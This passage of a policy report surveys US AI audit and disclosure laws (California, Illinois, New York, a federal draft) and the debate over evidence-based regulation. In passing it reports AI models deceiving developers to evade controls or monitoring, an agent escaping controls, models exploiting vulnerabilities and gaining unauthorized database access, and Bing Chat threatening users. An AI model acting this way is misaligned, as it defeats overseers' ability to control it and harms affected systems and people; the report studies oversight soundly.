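- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
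- lapses in cybersecurity

Earlier versions of SB 813 were much more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the changes, describes one in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone injured by a certified model sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. By July 2026, the legislature had replaced that plan with a seven-member commission that would write two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would define what a system needed to satisfy state law, and an "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have specialized in applying the advanced standard.

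The legislature removed the commission and both standards before the final vote. California now has a procedure for choosing expert auditors but has not defined the outcomes they are supposed to check. Under the arrangement described in Omidyar's letter, the state would define those outcomes. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies will help identify standards and criteria, and the agency will report their findings to the legislature.

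The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a voluntary framework. It is voluntary for developers, who can release a model without hiring an IVO, and missing a standard doesn't create liability by itself. IVOs must report to the state every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found in any model. Developers have one modest reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognized standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

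### Illinois requires an audit every year

Illinois became the first state to require audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The law applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This means a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The companies must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. From 2028, each company must hire an independent third party every year to check that it has met these requirements.

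The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
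- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

Only the company is sure to have the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, might therefore have to go to court to see everything the auditor wrote.

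The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered, and each later violation up to $3 million. The audit also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a capable model trained with fewer.

### The federal draft goes further

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO at least twice a year and whenever the director of CAISI asks.

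CAISI would license IVOs and could revoke a license for obsolete methods or a serious failure of independence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says IVOs would report their audits to CAISI and could refer violations to the US attorney general, or to state attorneys general who had opted in. CAISI would get $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, plus fees from IVOs and large developers. Violations of the draft's disclosure rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

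The draft would also make IVOs immune from claims over losses from a model they had audited. Accountants have no such blanket protection, and the prospect of a lawsuit is one reason they check carefully. Immunity might attract firms to a business in which a single mistake could bankrupt them. It would also leave the loss of a license as the main penalty for careless work.

| | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft |
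|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, at least twice a year |
| What does the auditor check? | Controls needed to comply with state law; IVOs have expertise in assessing risk | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework | Compliance, and whether the framework reduces risk enough |
| Who receives the report? | The client | The client in full; officials and the public with redactions | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |
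| Who can remove a bad auditor? | The Government Operations Agency | No licensing body | CAISI |

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require third-party audits and override state laws that put new duties of this kind on developers, but MLex (2026) reported in September that the bill had not advanced.

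### What a full audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for such audits in January 2026. Under their plan, auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

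The auditors would examine the whole company, because testing a model can't reveal every risk. A chatbot might refuse every dangerous request while its developer keeps the weights on a poorly protected server or lets staff use a more powerful internal model without supervision. The plan therefore gives auditors access to training processes, governance records and staff, as well as to the model.

Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Suppose a company claims its filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. A regulator could conclude that the filters passed the auditor's tests, provided the company had described its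 system honestly.

Level 2 auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's word and look at risk across the organization. They might check the 99% figure against the original test records and find out whether other products use the same filters. This would give a regulator reason to trust both the product and the company's safety practices.

Auditors take less on trust at level 3, and less still at level 4. Only at level 4 could they rule out significant deception by the company, which would let a regulator rely on the findings without trusting the developer at all. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organizationally infeasible for now. Audits today are therefore least reliable when a company sets out to deceive regulators, which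 is the case regulators should worry about most. Laws against false statements, such as the one in the Illinois act, have to address some of this risk.

Under the plan, each audit finding would also list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when a key condition changed. Auditors would alternate between big reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture and quick checks after a new release or a serious incident, and software would monitor the rest. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois is much slower, because a company that releases a model every two months will release six between audits.

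### Following a plan does not make a model safe

Most of the AI audits in these laws check only whether a developer did what it promised or what the law requires. Financial audits have the same limit. When accountants approve a company's accounts, they are saying that the accounts follow the rules, not that the company is a good investment.

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to give each new model 200 questions about making pathogens and hold back any model that answers more than 60% correctly. An auditor confirms that staff ran the test, that the model scored 45% and that the right executive approved the release. The developer has complied, but the questions may have been too easy to reveal anything, or a model that scores 45% may already be able to help someone build a weapon. A compliance auditor doesn't have to investigate either possibility.

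This kind of audit can also reward weak commitments. A second developer promises to hold back models that score 30% or higher, releases one that scores 35%, and gets a report listing a material deviation. The first developer's model scored higher on the same test of dangerous capabilities, yet its report is clean. The Illinois law requires a framework to describe how the developer sets its thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be, so a cautious lawyer would advise developers to promise less.

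Compliance audits are still useful because they can reveal when a company skips its own tests, and they give officials a specific broken promise to act on. But a legislator who hears that a model "passed its audit" should ask which standard the auditor used.

The federal draft would also require IVOs to judge safety by assessing whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

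This is a real pass mark, but it is very hard to apply. Suppose an auditor values a model's benefits at $50 billion and the damage from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. At 10%, it is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate this probability to within a factor of ten, so two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts. The definition would also let more useful models be more dangerous. A model with the same risks but benefits of $200 billion would pass even at 10%.

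### Can states license a profession that barely exists?

Business groups say these laws depend on auditors and standards that don't exist yet. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources to audit complex systems. BSA, a software industry group, argued in a statement quoted by MLex that California should build on national and international standards work instead of creating a separate regime.

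The law firm Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors in Illinois. Its *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now.

The objection is largely right about the facts, but those facts support a registry at least as well as they oppose one. California's committee staff concluded from the trade groups' letter that the main obstacle to required audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and by what standards. Legislators put audit requirements into earlier versions of SB 53, of a law on companion chatbots, and of a bill on AI in health care, but later removed all three. Firms have little reason to train AI auditors while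 no law requires audits, and legislators hesitate to require audits while there are so few auditors.

California's approach is to build the profession first and leave any mandate for later. The legislature also made concessions on standards. The Chamber had argued that no seven commissioners could know enough about every field that uses AI, including health care, finance and transportation. The final version of SB 813 relies on working groups and directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so an auditor who finds no suitable standard can proceed without one.

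Illinois instead set a date for its mandate, January 2028, which left the market 18 months to prepare. California doesn't have to open its registry until a year after that date, so the first auditors working under a mandate may not be registered with any state.

The companies facing these audits mostly support them. OpenAI and Anthropic backed all three state laws, although both want Congress to set a national standard. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia and Connecticut have already set up working groups and pilot programs.

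### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already requires audits of a simpler kind of AI. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination.

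For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is ignoring the law or doesn't use a covered tool.

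The city did little to find out which was which. In December 2025, the New York State comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's complaint line, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

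Frontier developers would find it harder to skip an audit unnoticed. Illinois uses revenue and training compute to define which companies need an audit, requires those companies to register, and publishes a list of them. If one of a handful of famous companies failed to publish its audit, journalists would notice within days.

A careless audit would be much harder to spot, and California, like New York, relies on complaints. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation. But the auditor's report goes to the client, which has no reason to complain that the audit was too easy. The most useful complaints would have to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. Financial regulators regularly inspect audit firms' work without waiting for complaints. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI,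 with the power to revoke accreditation, but neither California law creates routine inspections.

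## The case for disclosure first and rules later

Mandatory testing and licensed auditing both depend on standards that nobody has written yet. Some researchers and legislators therefore want governments to begin with disclosure. Companies would have to publish how they manage risk and what their tests found, and report serious incidents. Legislators would then use this information to decide which stricter rules to write. California took this approach in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed.

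Disclosure is meant to ease what policy researchers call the evidence dilemma. A government that regulates early has to guess which dangers are real and which remedies work, and it may get stuck with a rule that does little good. But waiting for proof may mean waiting until a disaster happens. The first International AI Safety Report described this problem in January 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of California's disclosure bill, quotes the report's warning that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if AI abilities advanced suddenly.

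Early choices tend to stick. Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold of 10^26 training operations as a stopgap, but California adopted the same figure in 2025 and Illinois in 2026.

### What a test is worth to a policymaker

A simple calculation shows when it is better to gather evidence before acting. Suppose a rule would cost society $10 million a year and completely prevent a harm that costs $100 million. There is a 25% chance that the danger is real, in which case the harm has a 20% chance of happening each year. Otherwise it never happens.

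Without a test, the expected harm is 0.25 × 0.20 × 100, or 5 a year. The rule costs 10, so the legislature is better off not adopting it.

Now suppose a perfect test reveals whether the danger is real. Three times out of four it finds nothing, and the legislature does what it would have done anyway. One time in four it finds the danger. The expected harm is then 20 a year, so the legislature adopts the rule at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 10. A one-in-four chance of gaining 10 is worth 2.5 a year. That is the most anyone should pay for the test, including what a disclosure law costs the companies that run it.

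A test that misses half of the dangerous cases finds the danger only one time in eight, so it is worth 1.25 a year. False alarms also reduce a test's value. If an otherwise perfect test wrongly flagged one in ten harmless cases, the legislature would adopt a useless rule 7.5% of the time, and the test would be worth 1.75 instead of 2.5.

A test has value only if its result could change the decision. It is worth nothing to a legislature that would ignore the result, and it can also be worth nothing when the harm is very large. If the harm costs 1,000 instead of 100, the expected harm is 50 a year, and the legislature should adopt the rule without waiting for a test. The test that misses half of the dangerous cases would not change that decision, because even after it finds nothing, there is a one-in-seven chance that the danger is real. The expected harm is then about 29 a year, nearly three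 times the cost of the rule.

Waiting for evidence therefore makes most sense when the rule is expensive and the harm is moderate. But disclosure laws like California's address catastrophes, so their supporters have to argue either that the chance of catastrophe is low or that nobody yet knows a rule that would prevent it. The second argument is stronger, because the example assumes a rule that works perfectly, and no such rule exists for frontier AI.

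### Evidence-based AI policy

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, makes the academic case for this approach. The 20 authors argue that policy should draw on scientific evidence and also help produce it. They want policymakers to look for ways to speed up research on types of risk that experts disagree about. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments need ways to combine credible findings and should help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

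In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors proposed a sliding scale on which "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of risk. A ban on releasing a class of models, for example, commits a government to much more than a duty to publish test results does. They called for research on the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted a blueprint matching policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can block rules that would produce that evidence.

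The blueprint matters because "rules later" is an empty promise if nobody has decided what would trigger the rules. A legislature could, for example, commit in advance to requiring outside testing once two developers report that their models give novices substantial help with a biological weapon. None of the state disclosure laws contains such a trigger.

### The California report

California turned to disclosure after Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and a state board to oversee the rules. During the debate, eight of California's members of Congress wrote in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In his veto message,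 Newsom wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study. It was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report does not support or oppose any particular bill.

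Evidence-based policy in medicine often relies on randomized trials, but the science of evaluating AI is too immature for that. The report therefore also counts computer simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing as evidence. By this standard, a legislature can act on a convincing red-team result before anyone has been hurt.

The report's central principle is "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to manage their own risks because they know their models best, but also gives outsiders ways to check. The report recommends publishing safety practices and test results, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal protection, and collecting reports of harm after release. It suggests requiring these reports from developers and inviting them from users.

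One argument for disclosure comes from the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it, so the public debate went on without the best evidence. AI developers similarly know the most about their models' abilities and risks. Disclosure is a good remedy for this problem if the companies have looked for the danger, but a tobacco company that had never studied cancer would have had nothing to disclose.

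### What SB 53 requires

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rewriting SB 53 to follow the report. Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

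A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights. The law defines catastrophic risk much as the Illinois law does. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the change within 30 days and explain the reason.

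| What a large developer discloses | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | At all times, with a review every year |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public | By the release of each new frontier model |
| Summaries of risks from using models inside the company | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |
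| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

The law addresses safety evaluations through the release summaries, in which a company must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. It can put all this in its system card. But the law doesn't prescribe any tests or a pass mark, so a company that checks for biological risk with a single multiple-choice exam only has to summarize that exam. If another company spends months on laboratory studies and finds something worrying, readers who compare the two summaries could easily conclude that the first company's model is safer.

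Companies may redact their documents on the same grounds as in Illinois, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. This ban gives the attorney general a specific rule to enforce if a leaked test record contradicts a system card.

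The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

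Only the last of these can occur without anyone being harmed. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. Starting in January 2027, it will send the governor and the legislature an anonymized summary every year.

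SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

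However, "covered" employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow definition to late amendments. The new protection doesn't cover a product engineer who happens to see an alarming test result. An older state law still protects her if she reports a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous even when its developer has broken no law.

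Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that hide one.

### The missing half of "trust but verify"

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the late start would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the audits before the final vote. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats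 New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. In 2026, California passed laws that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one.

Without audits, the state has few ways to verify what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

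Companies' promises are also hard to check because they are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and several measured their risk against their competitors'.

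The scores depend partly on the scorers' judgment, and they measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power is also harsh, but a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Vagueness matters more under SB 53 because a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. If a framework promises only to "consider" a pause, the attorney general would probably struggle to prove that the company didn't consider one.

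### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely resembles SB 53. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so a regulator experienced in supervising companies will read the disclosures. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated that provision away.

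In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer has to keep. A company could report on time that an agent had escaped its controls and then delete the logs that would show how. This is a serious gap in laws meant to collect evidence, and it would be easy to fix.

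### The first year in California

In *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, Singer and colleagues (2026) write that hypothetical risks became documented concerns during the law's first year. AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

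The authors still defend the approach and call SB 53 a critical first step. They think California's early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape its policy for years. They also identify three things that the state still has to do:

- strengthen the network of people and organizations that can evaluate models
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
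- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and could then improve itself very quickly

This is an assessment by insiders. Scott Singer, the study's lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California report. Cuéllar, who helped lead that report and now works at Anthropic, contributed to the study. Another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. They know the law well and have little reason to exaggerate its gaps, so their list of unfinished work is more persuasive than their praise.

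The Hugging Face break-in, which fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, shows why incident reporting is on the list. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. A regulator can learn as much about a model from a near miss as from an accident, with much less harm. A law meant to generate evidence should therefore give near misses the highest priority, yet SB 53 leaves most of them to voluntary reporting.

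The compute threshold creates another gap, because companies can release models below it, including most of the 2026 Claude models, without publishing the test summaries required for models above it. The California report advised the state to keep the ability to revise its thresholds and even replace the metric they use. SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions directly.

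Supporters of disclosure can fairly answer that a flawed law is better than none and that states can build on it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California has also begun considering further requirements sooner than skeptics might have expected. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations by mid-November on mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

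Legislators introduced several bills in early December. The proposals include placing independent safety auditors inside AI companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026) that one bill, AB 1, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. Another, SB 27, would limit the computing power companies can devote to AI research and delay the use of new models for that research.

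California is considering these rules about 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, but before the Office of Emergency Services has delivered its first annual summary of incidents.

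## The case for acting before the test evidence is in

California is collecting evidence first and deciding on stricter rules later. Some researchers think governments shouldn't wait for test results before regulating. They argue that tests are too weak and too slow to justify waiting, and that some of the most useful evidence will never appear unless a law requires it.

Casper and colleagues, computer scientists at MIT and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, made this argument in February 2025. They were replying to politicians, investors and academics who had called for "evidence-based" AI policy. One was Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. The three researchers agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a very high standard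 of proof defeats itself, because a government that postpones reporting rules for lack of evidence also goes without the evidence the reports would provide.

### Gaps in the evidence

A legislature that acts only on documented harms will neglect those that are hard to document. Open insults about an ethnic group are easy to detect, and developers can train a language model to stop producing them. The same model may still describe members of that group in subtly worse terms, which is much harder to measure. A lawmaker who saw only that the insults had stopped might think developers had solved the problem.

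Researchers also tend to study what concerns people in their own countries. Western work on fairness in AI focuses on race and gender, but India also has a history of caste, more religious conflict and 22 official languages. A test built around American categories wouldn't reveal that a hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants whose surnames are associated with a low caste.

A clean safety record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this success contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine flights in a row 39% of the time.

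Casper and colleagues also worry about who does the research. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Companies are also deeply involved in academic work. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organizations by number of papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. According to a 2020 study that the paper cites, a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or received money from them. In a version of the paper for another conference, Casper and colleagues add that companies sometimes engage in "safety washing", or presenting research as especially useful for safety when it isn't.

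Some of these pressures can lead people to overstate danger. A company can benefit from alarming results if they make its product look powerful or lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Safety researchers also find it easier to raise money when the risks look serious. A regulator should ask who paid for alarming findings as well as reassuring ones.

Evidence reaches American regulators partly through public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. These findings don't fit the theory that companies capture regulators by burying them in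 technical material that nobody else can match. Roughly half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own work about as often.

Tran and colleagues counted citations, which are a poor measure of influence, and companies can also reach officials through lobbying and testimony. The study also could not detect test results that a company withholds, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. But it does suggest that the bigger problem is what companies leave out of the public record. The industry also calls for evidence-based policy while supplying less evidence than its critics.

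### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subjects removed and invite readers to guess which one concerns AI. In the first, from 1965, a cancer doctor tells Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The second, which is the one about AI, comes from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. The third is from a 1990 paper arguing that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry facing regulation keeps asking for more research. They close by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

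But by 1965, the evidence on smoking was in. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues describes strong studies from the 1950s, including one from 1954 that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Anyone who honestly applied the doctor's standard in 1965 would have acted. Instead, the first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack, as the companies had wanted. The tobacco case shows how an industry can prolong a debate after the evidence has arrived, which is a different problem from having to act before the evidence arrives.

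There is no equivalent of those studies for the most extreme AI risks. AI companies have also behaved differently so far. Leading developers publish some alarming findings about their own models, and Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a law that would let the government block the company's releases, neither of which cigarette companies did. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives.

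Climate change is a closer match, because the worst harm lay in the future and much of the evidence came from models. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company emphasized uncertainty in public. But climate predictions rest on physics that outsiders can check, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what a language model will do.

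Both histories support compulsory disclosure and independent checks, because companies held evidence that the public couldn't see. They provide much weaker support for banning a product whose dangers nobody has demonstrated.

### Rules on process and rules on substance

Casper and colleagues mostly ask for disclosure and checks. They distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information.

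The paper sets out 15 regulatory goals, all of them process rules that don't depend on which risks turn out to be real. Developers of frontier models could, for example, have to:

- register each model with the government, even if they don't plan to release it
- assess the model's risks and have an independent third party do the same
- monitor how people use the model after release and report on its effects
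- document their computing resources, including where the machines are
- document whether they have a procedure for shutting the model down
- report substantial incidents promptly

Other goals include setting up government AI institutes, protecting whistleblowers and labeling AI-generated content. In February 2025, the paper rated nine of the 15 goals as fully adopted in the European Union and only one, a government institute, in the United States. State laws such as SB 53 have since added several more for the largest American developers.

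Most of the goals require companies to write things down, which legal risk discourages. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about describing a danger in an email, because an opponent could later use it in court. Casper and colleagues cite a 1981 case against Ford as an example of internal documents being used against a company. A company that never investigates a danger may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that investigates and keeps good records. Requiring documentation removes this advantage. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a defendant's records with those of similar developers, so a company that skipped a test its competitors ran would have to explain why.

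### Testing a model apart from its use

An employee of an AI developer told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some companies avoid evaluations so that nobody can hold them accountable for flaws found later. The employee was one of 16 people interviewed for *Under the radar?*, which also draws on a review of the research literature. Four interviewees worked for developers, four worked for independent evaluators, and eight came from academia and civil society. The sample was small and the interviews date from late 2023 to early 2024, so the study is better evidence about the inherent limits of testing than about what companies do today.

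The institute thinks evaluations are useful and wants governments to invest in them. But it warns policymakers not to base major decisions on them alone, partly because nobody can test a model's safety "in a vacuum". Harm also depends on who uses the model, how the product presents its answers and which tools it can operate.

Suppose a model gets one question in a thousand about drug doses wrong. For a student who checks the answers in a textbook, this is a minor nuisance. A hospital that uses the same model to fill in 2,000 prescriptions a day will get about two wrong, and whether they hurt anyone depends on how carefully a pharmacist reads them. The model's test score is the same in both cases. Other harms, such as effects on jobs or culture, arise only when millions of people use a technology, and laboratory tests can't reproduce those conditions.

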